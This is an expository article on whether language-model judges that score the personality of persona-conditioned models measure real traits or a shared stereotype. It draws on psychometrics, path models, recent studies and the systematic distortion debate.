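# Circularity when language models grade the personality of language models

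## What it means for a language model to grade personality

Large language models are programs that generate text, and researchers often use one (the judge) to rate the personality that another (the target) shows in its writing. In a typical study, a researcher instructs the target to behave like an outgoing person, collects its replies and has the judge score how extraverted they sound. This method is popular because developers want chatbots whose character they can set and check, and because a judge usually costs less than human raters. But both models may have learned what an outgoing person sounds like from the same sources, so a high score may show only that the target produced the familiar signs and the judge recognised them.

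### Traits and how psychologists measure them

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way. For example, someone who scores high on extraversion should be sociable in different situations and over time, according to Noba's *Personality Traits*, a chapter of an open psychology textbook. The broad traits in the standard model, the Big Five, are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (trust and kindness) and neuroticism (anxiety and low mood).

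HEXACO, a rival model with six traits, adds honesty-humility. In *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, Lee and Ashton describe very low scorers on this trait as people who flatter others to get what they want and are inclined to break rules for profit. *Connectedness to Nature and to Humanity* explains that extraversion, conscientiousness and openness stay much the same as in the Big Five, while the content of agreeableness and neuroticism is redistributed among three HEXACO traits. A quick temper, for instance, usually counts toward neuroticism in the Big Five and against agreeableness in HEXACO. Two studies that report "agreeableness" can therefore be measuring different things, and a judge whose instructions don't define the word has to rely on whatever meaning it learned in training.

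Psychologists mostly measure traits by asking people. In self-report, a person rates statements such as "am full of energy" on a fixed scale, and the researcher adds up the answers. According to Noba's *Personality Assessment*, only the person has direct access to their own thoughts and feelings, but people also tend to flatter themselves, especially when a job depends on the result. Even so, self-rated conscientiousness predicts grades and job performance. In the other classic method, an observer such as a friend, spouse or boss rates the person on similar statements. Observers have seen a lot of the person's behaviour, and their ratings can predict job performance better than self-ratings do. But they cannot see the person's thoughts, and they usually like the person they are rating.

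A language model judge resembles an observer who doesn't know the subject. It has only a transcript, often a short one, and whatever it learned in training about how personality shows in text.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result, and validity is how well it measures what its users claim it measures. An extraversion test that only asked adults for their shoe size would be very reliable, since the answer would hardly change from week to week, but it would not be a valid measure of extraversion.

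Psychologists check a measure's validity in two ways. Convergent validity means that the measure correlates with other measures of the same trait. In one study that Noba describes, researchers recorded the sounds around participants for two days, and people who talked more often scored higher on extraversion, whether they rated themselves or observers rated them. A measure has discriminant validity if it correlates only weakly with measures of other traits. If people's extraversion scores correlated strongly with their agreeableness scores, the test would probably be measuring something more general, such as how likeable a person seems.

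*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), the classic treatment of the subject, bears directly on language model judges. It defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. The two ideas sit on one continuum because independence is a matter of degree. The paper also shows that relying on a single method can be badly misleading. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy and of honesty correlated at 0.74, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of the pattern in the classmates' ratings came from the act of rating and had little to do with courtesy as the other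 test measured it. Psychologists use the term method variance for differences in scores that come from how a trait is measured.

The same gap turns up when researchers give questionnaires to language models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 models this way and warned that reliable answers about agreeableness need not reflect agreeable behaviour in other tasks. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, and drew five scales from the answers. Each scale was internally consistent, at 0.93 or better out of 1, but the models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09, on average, with the ratings that 151 people gave to the models' replies.

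### The usual procedure

An invented example shows how a judge comes to report a trait score. The researcher starts from a trait profile, here high extraversion, and turns it into an instruction for the target: "You are outgoing, talkative and energetic." This step is called persona conditioning. Many studies also run the target without a profile to see its default assistant, the helpful and polite character that a chat model shows when nobody assigns it another. The researcher then gives the target a situation: a colleague has invited it to a party where it will know nobody. The target replies, "Count me in! I love meeting new people. Will there be dancing?"

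The researcher then pastes this reply into a second prompt, for the judge, along with a rubric (a short scoring guide). The rubric might define extraversion as "sociable, energetic, talkative" and set a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The judge gives the reply a 5. After a few hundred such items, the average is perhaps 4.7 with the persona and 3.4 without it. The researcher reports that the target can express extraversion, although the target hasn't done anything that an extravert would do and an introvert would avoid.

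Real studies follow this pattern closely. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hold 1,080 short conversations in English and 1,080 in Japanese, as a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer. Some prompts told it to be high in one trait, and others specified no trait. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored all five traits from 1 to 5. The extraversion prompt described GPT-5.2 as "active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative", and Gemini's rubric defined extraversion as "sociable, energetic, assertive", so two of the rubric's three words were already in the prompt.

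Repeated words don't fully explain the scores. The prompt and rubric for conscientiousness had two words in common ("organized" and "reliable"), those for neuroticism had one, and those for agreeableness had none. Yet in the analysis that combined traits, roles and styles, the trait prompt accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in scores for conscientiousness, 68 percent for neuroticism and about 12 percent for agreeableness. If the target and judge share something that affects the scores, it is more likely a general idea of each trait than a list of adjectives.

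In *LMLPA*, an earlier system, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewrote the 44 items of a standard Big Five questionnaire as open questions for a chatbot. The target and the judge are more closely linked here, because OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo both answered the questions and scored the answers. One extraversion item asks how much the model uses exclamation points or expresses strong positive emotions. The judge therefore scores the target's description of its own style, so the method is a kind of self-report in prose. To test whether the system could detect a change of personality, Zheng and colleagues instructed models to be, for example, "very warm" and "very kind", and treated those instructions as the "ground truth". They treated convergent and discriminant validity as not applicable because, they said, no comparable instrument existed.

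They compared the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, with three human raters on 44 answers and found correlations between 0.83 and 0.88. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, ran a similar check on GPT-4o, which had judged essays, social media posts and chats by five persona-conditioned models. Its agreement with 100 hand-labelled examples was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though those examples also covered happiness, occupation and politics. These checks suggest that a judge interprets a text roughly as people do, but they don't test whether the target model would behave the same way elsewhere.

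### Where the circle lies

A judge's score is evidence of a trait only to the extent that it depends on the trait, and not on something the judge and target share. Both models learned from large collections of text that probably included personality quizzes, psychology textbooks and novels with stock extraverts. Developers then tuned both into assistants, a stage called post-training, which may have given them a similar cheerful, courteous manner. Each may therefore have learned the same textbook description of an extravert as someone who loves parties and uses exclamation marks. If the target writes its reply from that description and the judge scores the reply against it, the two will agree, but their agreement is not independent evidence that the target has the trait.

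The researcher can add to the overlap through the choice of prompt. Nagao and colleagues took their trait adjectives from an earlier language model study, which had taken them from a 1992 introduction to the five-factor model. Textbook descriptions of personality can thus enter a study through the prompt as well as through both models' training.

The circularity hides the difference between valid trait expression and stereotyped display. Valid trait expression is text or behaviour that reflects the tendency the trait names and predicts behaviour elsewhere. A stereotyped display is text that shows the textbook signs of the trait, whether or not any matching behaviour follows. The two can look identical on the page, so the party reply earns a 5 in either case.

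*Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) provides some evidence of how much different models share a conception of personality traits. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote life stories from the HEXACO scores of 290 real people, and Anthropic's Sonnet scored the stories without seeing the profiles. Sonnet's scores correlated at about 0.75 with the people's own questionnaire results. When the stories were written by Mercury 2, a model that generates text by a quite different technique, the correlation was about 0.69. The study interprets this as a sign that links between personality and language come from the training data and not from one way of generating text. A conception of the traits shared by the models would also produce this result.

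The agreement can still be useful. A game designer who wants a character to come across as extraverted needs little more than a recognisable display. Nagao and colleagues likewise claim only to estimate how personality comes across, and say that agreement between their two judges does not establish that people would agree. It is a mistake to read the score as a fact about how the target tends to behave.

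### Three complaints that need separating

Critics of model judges often treat three complaints as one, though each has its own remedy. The complaints are that the judge is unreliable, that it favours models related to it, and that it measures a shared stereotype.

An unreliable judge might give the party reply a 5 today and a 3 tomorrow, or give it a different score when the scale is reversed. Zheng and colleagues tested for the second problem by reversing the order of the options. GPT-4-Turbo's scores before and after agreed at 0.88, against 0.28 for Llama 3, a small open model from Meta that they then dropped as a judge. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 more cautiously, only sorting replies into coarse bins and discarding those scored from 30 to 70. Repeating the grading and averaging the scores also helps with random error. But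 Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error one of validity. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time, so a judge that consistently applies a stereotype could be extremely reliable.

Favouritism means that a judge scores text from its own model family too generously. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share data, architecture or training methods. Some researchers use "circularity" for the narrowest form of favouritism, in which a model rates its own text. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 345 generated survey answers. The model's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on its own text than on human text. A method that scored answers by similarity of meaning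 also lost 15 points between human text and the model's text, so the model gained no visible advantage from having written the answers. Survey answers are not personality displays, but the result suggests that self-rating does not necessarily inflate accuracy.

Of these complaints, only the shared stereotype is circular in the full sense. A perfectly consistent judge from an unrelated company, with no favourites, can still give the party reply a 5 because it contains everything that both models associate with extraverts. Contreras reports a pattern consistent with this worry. On a scale for responsiveness, which resembles a portrait of a good assistant, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings of their behaviour but at only 0.18 with human ratings. No judge rated models from its own provider, so favouring one's own provider cannot explain the pattern if it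 holds up. Contreras calls it suggestive, given 25 models and a single uncorrected test.

Favouritism can still add to the circularity. A judge from the same model family as the target is more likely to have learned to treat the same phrases as signs of a trait. If it also favours familiar prose, it may give even higher scores to replies that already score well because they fit the stereotype.

Agreement with human raters on the same text is only a partial remedy for circularity. *PERSONA* (2026) uses "evaluation circularity" to mean that a judge may diverge from human judgment, and addresses this concern by reporting correlations above 0.87 between two model judges and the average of three experts. This is good evidence that the model judges are not reading the text in some odd way that humans don't share. But experts also know what a textbook extravert sounds like, so they could be recognising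 the same display as the models.

A judge from another company may reduce favouritism, but it can have the same conception of the trait. Testing for a shared stereotype requires evidence about the trait that does not come from a language model's judgment. For the party example, that could be a count of how often the "extraverted" target starts conversations in a later task where nobody has asked it to be sociable.

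## How a judge can recover a trait without measuring it

When a researcher tells a target model to be extraverted and a judge then scores its text as extraverted, the judge has recovered the label the researcher assigned. Studies of persona conditioning often report this recovery as a main result. The judge can recover the label very accurately even when its score predicts little about what the target does elsewhere.

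### Four quantities in the party experiment

Suppose a researcher runs the party experiment on many personas, from very shy to very outgoing. Each persona has four numbers. L is the label, the level of extraversion the researcher assigned. S is the strength of the stereotyped display in the persona's text. J is the judge's score. B measures behaviour outside the text, such as how often the persona starts conversations in a later task.

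The label shapes the display, and the display shapes the score (L → S → J). The display may also go along with the behaviour, strongly or weakly. Statisticians call such a diagram a path model. In a simple chain, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way. In an invented example, L and S correlate at 0.9, S and J also correlate at 0.9, but S and B correlate at only 0.3. Then:

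- the judge recovers the label at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- the judge predicts behaviour at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common. The judge's scores share about 66 percent of their variation with the labels and about 7 percent with the behaviour.

A correlation of 0.27 is not worthless. People's own personality scores typically correlate at only 0.10 to 0.20 with their choices in economic tasks, according to *Stories of Your Life as Others*. The mistake is to report the 0.81 as though it were about behaviour. As these invented variations show, recovery stays at 0.81 whether the display has everything or nothing to do with behaviour:

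| Invented case | L–S | S–J | S–B | Recovery of label (L–J) | Prediction of behaviour (J–B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Display unrelated to behaviour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Display closely tied to behaviour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Perfect judge | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Perfect judge and perfect display | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

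The multiplication assumes that the relationships are roughly linear and that the judge's score is connected to the label and the behaviour only through the display. A judge might notice something that isn't part of the stereotype but does track behaviour, such as how the persona talks about a shy guest, and its score would then correlate with behaviour at more than 0.27. If S–J stays at 0.9 and S–B at 0.3 but the second assumption fails, the correlation between score and behaviour could lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69.

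A judge can also pick up information about a trait from sources other than the trait instruction. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) had four models play people seeking help and a panel of four models estimate each character's traits. When GPT-4.1 played the characters from a specified personality profile, the estimates correlated with that profile at 0.78. When it played them without seeing the profile, the correlation was still 0.41, because the scenario and the character's demographic details also suggested a personality. Across the four models, the correlation without a profile ranged from 0.29 to 0.41. Supplying the profile raised the correlation, but without this control, researchers would have attributed the full 0.78 to the profile.

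### Why more data or a better judge does not close the gap

Collecting more data lets a researcher estimate a weak correlation more precisely but does not make it stronger. With 100 personas, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.27 runs from about 0.08 to 0.44. With 10,000 personas, it runs from about 0.25 to 0.29.

A more consistent judge helps only slightly. Averaging many scores for each text reduces random error and might raise S–J from 0.9 to nearly 1, which would raise recovery to 0.90 and prediction to 0.30. Both figures are proportional to the judge's accuracy, so in this example prediction stays at a third of recovery however accurate the judge becomes. If the target's text matches its label more closely, recovery improves but prediction doesn't, unless the target's behaviour changes too.

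Asking the judge to explain its scores doesn't solve the problem either. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that studies of such explanations have mostly assessed face validity, or whether the explanations look sensible. None of the studies they reviewed tested whether the explanations accurately described how the judge reached its score.

The gap depends on the link between display and behaviour, and some evidence suggests that this link is often weak in real models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires and behavioural tasks in separate sessions. Persona prompts changed how the models described themselves but generally did not change their behaviour to match. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B gave answers that reliably tracked their behaviour under persona prompts, and even their answers tracked it less closely than under the study's other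 prompting method. The models were answering questionnaires, not writing free text, so the results bear on S only indirectly.

A weak link can also mean that the researcher chose a poor measure of behaviour. If a task gives nobody a chance to be sociable, its results won't correlate with extraversion in models or in people. *ActTraitBench* (2026), a behavioural test for language models, addresses this by keeping only scenarios in which human participants' behaviour correlated with the expected trait.

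Recovering a label is more like communication than measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports how Luca Mari, who works on measurement theory, distinguishes the two: a sender's message can be known exactly without transmitting it, whereas an object's state can't be known exactly without measuring it. In a persona experiment, the researcher wrote the label, so it is easy to check whether the judge recovered it, but there is no such record of the target's lasting tendency, if it has one.

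The same entry quotes the psychologist Denny Borsboom's definition of validity: a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. By that standard, a judge can validly measure the assigned label, since changing the label changes the score. It can also be a reasonable measure of the display, which is all Nagao and colleagues claim.

### A round trip from questionnaire to story and back

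Wigler, Tsfasman and Hrkalovic tested a long transmission of this kind in *Stories of Your Life as Others* (April 2026). They started with 290 people who had filled in a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and nine other scales, on subjects such as trust and social anxiety. An earlier research project had recorded these people talking in pairs.

Claude Opus 4.6 received each person's 60 answers, all their scale scores, biographical facts from the conversation transcripts, and a short description of the person's appearance. From these it wrote a prompt of about 1,000 words describing the person's character, with concrete examples of behaviour. GPT-4.1 then played the person in a 24-part life-story interview that produced roughly 8,000 words. Sonnet 4.6 read the story, without the prompt or the original answers, and estimated how the person would have answered each of the 60 items.

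For the six HEXACO traits, Sonnet's estimates correlated with the people's real scores at 0.750 on average, from 0.682 for conscientiousness to 0.825 for extraversion. Correlations for the nine other scales were lower, from 0.314 to 0.645. When Sonnet scored the prompts directly instead of the stories, the average for the HEXACO traits was 0.882.

The 0.882 comes from something close to a copying test, because Opus saw the 60 answers when it wrote the prompt. It shows that little information was lost when one model turned numbers into prose and another turned the prose back into numbers. The 0.750 is more impressive, because GPT-4.1 had to express the profile through scenes, memories and opinions, and most of the profile could still be recovered. In the path model, both numbers describe the path from L to J.

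Wigler and colleagues describe 0.750 as 85 percent of the human ceiling. The ceiling is a median correlation of 0.887 between two sets of scores, from a study in which people took a longer HEXACO questionnaire twice, 13 days apart. This retest figure reflects how much people's answers change over two weeks, while Opus worked from a single fixed set of answers, so the comparison doesn't show that Sonnet knows people 85 percent as well as they know themselves. As Wigler and colleagues acknowledge, 0.750 also isn't comparable with the 0.37 to 0.53 that earlier studies achieved on text by real people, since GPT-4.1 wrote its stories to express a profile.

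A correlation is also unaffected by errors that shift everyone's score by the same amount. Opus's prompts made participants look about half a point more honest and humble, on a five-point scale, than their own answers did, and a larger shift would not have lowered the correlation. The correlation of 0.750 therefore supports claims about which participants are more extraverted than others, but not about how extraverted any of them is.

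### What the controls rule out

Wigler and colleagues checked whether the result depended on one pair of models by using three story-writers (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast) and three scorers (Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash). Recovery across the nine pairs ranged from 0.719 to 0.750. It was 0.611 when the scorer was OLMo, an open model whose training data does not include the participants' dataset. These results make it unlikely that recovery depended on a private code shared by GPT-4.1 and Sonnet, or on the scorers having memorised the data.

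They don't rule out a stereotype shared by all the models, which would produce the same agreement. There is direct evidence that the models share biases. Two scorers with different architectures made almost the same pattern of systematic errors (a correlation of 0.994), which Wigler and colleagues attribute to shared training. They also acknowledge that they could not fully exclude shared biases, because all the models they tested had learned from large amounts of English web text.

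Writing a story that displays a trait and recognizing the trait in a story are different skills. In a subsample of 154 people, other scorers recovered the profiles from Sonnet 4.6's stories at only about 0.65, the weakest result for stories by any of the leading commercial models, even though Sonnet was the best scorer. A low recovery figure can therefore come from a target that displays traits faintly, a judge that reads them badly, or both.

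Another control tested whether models could match the stories to their profiles without biographical clues. Gemini 3 Flash removed details such as job and home town from the prompts, leaving only descriptions of personality. Three models then tried to pick the right description for each story from a line-up of five. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast both got about 79 percent right, compared with 20 percent for guessing, so the stories contain a good deal of the personality description. But the right description came from the same prompt that GPT-4.1 had used to write the story. The test therefore shows that the story fits its instructions, and the result would be the same if both consisted of stereotypes. The four wrong descriptions were also chosen at random, so many of them probably described people with very different characters.

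The third matcher, Gemini, scored 95.2 percent. Wigler and colleagues set this result aside because Gemini had also prepared the stripped descriptions, which they suspect gave it an advantage. If they are right, the 16-point gap roughly measures how much a judge can gain from having worked on the material earlier, although Gemini may also be better at matching.

The researchers also searched the stories, about 2.3 million words in all, and found no sentence that nearly reproduced a questionnaire item. This rules out the crudest form of circularity, in which GPT-4.1 repeats questionnaire items and Sonnet recognises them. But the search counted shared words, so it would miss a paraphrase. For example, "Rooms full of strangers suit me" shares no words with "I enjoy large parties", but a judge could easily use the first to answer the second. On average, each story contained about eight self-descriptions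 that shared a theme with questionnaire items.

### From the stories to real conversations

Wigler and colleagues also compared the stories with the participants' recorded conversations to test, for example, whether people who had unusually warm stories written for them were also warm in conversation. Language models rated the stories on ten features, including warmth, dominance, humour and vulnerability, and then rated the three-minute conversations of 248 of the same people in the same way.

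The ratings of the stories and the conversations were only weakly correlated. The correlations averaged 0.184, which corresponds to about 3 percent of the variation, and ranged from 0.084 for humour to 0.268 for vulnerability. Wigler and colleagues consider a modest figure unsurprising, since a long reflection on one's life is very different from a short task with a partner. Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlations, and the models agreed less about the conversations (0.48) than about the stories (0.76). Even a generous correction for this noise raises the average only to about 0.30.

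Even the 0.184 should be treated cautiously. The study reports that nine of the ten correlations were statistically significant at a threshold of 0.005, but only five of the p-values it lists meet that threshold. A separate breakdown gives an average of 0.159 for GPT-4.1's stories and 0.139 to 0.149 for those of three other models. The prompts also contained facts from conversation transcripts. If someone had mentioned a painful divorce in conversation, GPT-4.1 could have put the divorce in the story, and the raters would then have found both texts vulnerable regardless of the person's traits. Finally, language models did all the rating, so part of the correlation could be method variance. Wigler and colleagues raise this last concern and recommend human ratings.

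The 0.184 comes from comparing each story with the behaviour of the person it portrays, so it is also not the link between S and B in the path model. A researcher who wants to simulate those 290 people needs this comparison. For a developer who wants to know how a chatbot with an "extraverted" persona will behave, the relevant B is the chatbot's own behaviour in other tasks, which the study did not measure.

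A finding about emotional ups and downs is better evidence that the signal is real. Emotionality is the HEXACO trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety and sentimentality. In the stories, people with high emotionality swung more between positive and negative sections (a correlation of 0.303), and stories by three other models showed the same pattern. In the real conversations, people with high emotionality also varied more in how positive they were from one partner to the next (a correlation of 0.170). Borrowed biographical facts can't explain the second correlation, because it compares the conversations with questionnaire answers and involves no stories. It suggests that the models' shared stereotype of an emotional person is partly true of real people, in which case the link between S and B is above zero.

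Personality was nevertheless much easier to detect in the stories than in the real conversations. When a program sorted the texts by topic, without any information about traits, the strongest correlation between a topic and a trait was 0.478 in the stories and 0.153 in the conversations. Some of this difference must come from the conversations being short. But GPT-4.1 also gave nearly all its narrators the same average sentence length, whereas real speakers differed widely. It expressed personality almost entirely through what the narrators said, which is where a judge that knows the textbook signs of a trait would look.

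### Is the circularity unavoidable?

Some critics would object to any such study, whatever its controls. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that when one language model judges another, the justification is "circular by construction". They write about software in which a language model calls other tools and acts on the results. They sort the tools by what each contributes. A sensor or a database lookup observes the world, a sorting routine rearranges existing observations, and a language model generates new claims. In their terms, a claim has warrant only if accepted rules of inference connect it to observations.

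In this argument, circularity follows from three assumptions about the software. It treats the outputs of models and tools as interchangeable, it accepts every tool result as an observation, and it lets claims generated by models influence which claims it asserts. One generated claim can then count as support for another even though nobody has observed anything new. A more capable judge doesn't help, because even an ideal language model would produce claims rather than observations.

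This argument describes a real error in personality research. A researcher who records the judge's 5 for the party reply as an observation of extraversion is treating a generated claim as evidence. But the argument doesn't show that every evaluation by a model is circular. Romanchuk and Bondar present it as a result about a common software design, not a logical necessity, and they offer no measurements. A researcher who treats the 5 as a hypothesis, and compares it with a count of how often the target starts conversations, no longer assumes that every output is an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar's scheme allows for this, since it accepts tools that observe the world.

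Classifying studies as either circular or not also hides large differences in degree. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models write personas from people's answers to a personality questionnaire, then had the personas take the same questionnaire. The new scores differed only slightly from the originals, but the persona descriptions closely mirrored some of the questionnaire's items. This design is more circular than that of the round-trip study, where a different model had to infer the answers from a story.

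*Personality Latents* (2026) describes a looser design. Researchers condition a model on samples of a person's writing and ask it neutral questions, for example about a plan that fell through at the last minute. They then score the replies with a program trained only on real people's posts, so the program can't have learned a convention that only models use for showing a trait. It still scores only text, and its scores give no information about B.

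Researchers can also measure circularity, at least when they have an independent standard to compare the judge with. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues did this for search systems in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025). They ranked 60 systems from a public 2024 evaluation twice, once by human assessments of the documents each system found and once by the assessments of Umbrela, a language model judge. The two rankings agreed at 0.84 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers then used Umbrela's grades to re-sort each system's results and had Umbrela evaluate them again. Agreement with the human ranking fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human assessors.

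The re-sorting had also improved the search results by human standards, even though it made the judge worse at telling which system was best. A developer who tries many persona prompts and keeps those that the judge scores highest is doing something similar. This may produce a more recognisable extravert but leave the judge's scores of little use for comparing the best prompts.

Dietz and colleagues also warn that hiding the marking scheme from a system doesn't help if a language model can guess it, and they suggest testing this by asking a model to predict what is hidden. A marking scheme for personality is probably very easy to guess. A target asked to be extraverted will produce sociable, energetic and talkative text even if it has never seen a marking scheme that lists those words.

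In other fields, researchers have reduced the problem by having the judge rely on outside material. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for grading machine-written reports, bases its questions on source documents and uses a judge from a different model family. This combination held up against a test designed to expose circular judging. No source document records how extraverted a target is, so personality researchers have to collect the evidence themselves.

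Philosophers of science have long discussed a similar problem with thermometers. Using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated looks circular, because the thermometer only works if mercury expands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the circle is harmless if someone can check the mercury thermometer against one that doesn't rely on the same law, such as one that measures gas pressure at constant volume. Luchetti (2024) similarly argues in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* that circularity becomes a threat in psychology when there is no independent way to assess a procedure.

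This favours the weaker claim, that circularity comes in degrees. But researchers need an independent check to measure the degree and tell a harmless circle from a serious one. Luchetti gives the example of Gustav Fechner, who tried to measure the intensity of sensations in the nineteenth century. Fechner assumed that all people share the same physiology, so he experimented mostly on himself. The assumption was too simple, but it gave later researchers a first standard to test and improve. Luchetti adds that such assumptions are much harder to justify when researchers want to find differences between individuals, as with personality traits. Researchers who rely on a model judge assume that a display of extraversion goes with extraverted behaviour, and they can test this by measuring the behaviour.

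## Knowing trait words and recognising behaviour

The textbook picture of an extravert comes from the way people describe one another, and psychologists built their trait models largely from those descriptions. A language model trained on text therefore learns the vocabulary of personality and the beliefs that go with it. It may or may not also learn how people with a given trait behave.

### Where the textbook picture comes from

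According to the lexical hypothesis, people coin words for the differences between people that matter most to them, so a dictionary contains a rough inventory of personality traits. Saucier (2007) notes in *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality* that such distinctions make up an important part of a language's vocabulary. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert published a list of about 18,000 English terms for describing people. Over the next half-century, psychologists collected ratings of people on such terms and used factor analysis to find groups of terms whose ratings rose and fell together. This work produced the Big Five, and similar work in other languages produced HEXACO.

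People also have beliefs about which traits go together, and psychologists call these beliefs an implicit personality theory. Someone who hears that a colleague they haven't met is outgoing will probably expect her to be cheerful and talkative too. In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found that two dimensions organised such beliefs, one running from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Psychologists now usually call these dimensions warmth and competence.

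An implicit personality theory may be right. Outgoing people, for example, may really be more cheerful on average. But people could also expect outgoing colleagues to be talkative only because the two words mean nearly the same thing.

### Similar meaning and actual behaviour

The anthropologist Roy D'Andrade raised this possibility in 1965 and later developed it with Richard Shweder into the "systematic distortion hypothesis". They argued that people who rate someone from memory confuse "what is like what" with "what goes with what". Shweder (2020) gives examples in his memoir *Roy G. D'Andrade*. "Talkative", "adventurous" and "sociable" sound like parts of one character, but a recluse may talk a great deal at dinner. People who are unusually anxious on aeroplanes are not typically more anxious than others at the dentist.

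Shweder and D'Andrade's main evidence was a 1979 review of seven studies in which observers recorded behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. For each pair of behaviours, Shweder and D'Andrade compared the correlation in the records, the correlation in the memory ratings, and the similarity in meaning between the two descriptions. On average, the pattern in the memory ratings correlated at 0.75 with similarity of meaning and at only about 0.25 with the pattern in the records. They concluded that raters had supplied a pattern that was mostly absent from the behaviour. They did not deny that people differ from one another in stable ways.

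Jack Block and two colleagues objected that counting behaviours is too crude to capture complex psychological concepts. Shweder and D'Andrade replied that this was true but irrelevant, because they needed a simple record to test memory against.

Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits: Fact or Fiction?*, made a more damaging criticism of the records. Observers typically picked the one category that best fitted each act. An observer who recorded a remark as "suggests" would not also record it as "advises", although the two overlap, so related behaviours looked unrelated in the records. In one of Shweder and D'Andrade's studies, "advise" and "suggest" correlated at 0.51 in the memory ratings and at zero in the records.

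To test the explanation, Romer and Revelle showed eight graduate students 32 descriptions of eight invented men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students chose which of eight traits best fit each description, and the other four rated each description on all eight. Everyone then rated the men from memory.

| Average correlation between | Seven earlier studies | Students who chose one trait | Students who rated all traits |
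|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning and memory ratings | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Meaning and immediate record | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Immediate record and memory ratings | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The distortion appeared when students had to choose one trait and disappeared when they rated them all. This shows that the recording method can produce the pattern, although it doesn't prove that it did so in the earlier studies. The experiment was very small, and its descriptions already contained trait words, so nobody had to decide whether Rick's behaviour at the meeting amounted to self-confidence.

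Romer and Revelle also kept a role for meaning, but moved it from memory to the moment of observation. They considered its influence there legitimate, because an observer has to know what "praise" means to recognise praise. This is the influence that matters for a language model judge, which has the whole transcript and does not need to reconstruct behaviour from a hazy memory, but still has to decide which words fit the text.

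Semin and Greenslade argued in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, a 1985 reply, that similarity of meaning affects ratings on trait adjectives but not ratings on verbs that describe behaviour. If they are right, a judge's report that someone interrupted twice should be more reliable than its report that someone is dominant.

Psychologists no longer have to choose between real traits and an illusion of language. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, list five reasons why ratings of, say, "joyful" and "jealous" might be related:

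- A common cause, such as a genetic disposition, affects both characteristics.
- One characteristic causes the other.
- The words overlap in meaning.
- Raters describe people they like more favourably.
- Some raters agree with almost any statement.

When a model judge gives a cheerful reply high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the two traits go together in the target model, the rubric's definitions overlap, or the judge scores all pleasant text generously. Any mixture of these can produce the same correlation.

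### How much a model can learn from wording alone

Researchers can now measure how far meaning alone predicts people's answers to a questionnaire. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences, with similar lists for similar meanings. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, embedded the 50 statements of a Big Five questionnaire and compared the similarities with answers from 874,434 people. People tended to give more similar answers to statements that were closer in meaning, with a correlation of 0.46. The embedding model thus recovered part of the questionnaire's structure without using any of the answers.

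The openness factor it recovered closely matched the one in people's answers (0.92, where 1 is identical), but the agreeableness factor did not (0.52), and it mixed most of the extraversion statements with some of the agreeableness ones. It also treated statements from opposite ends of the same trait as about as similar as statements about different traits (0.58 against 0.57), although people answer opposites in opposite ways. A chat model used as a judge can presumably tell that "quiet" is the opposite of "talkative", so it may not make these particular errors.

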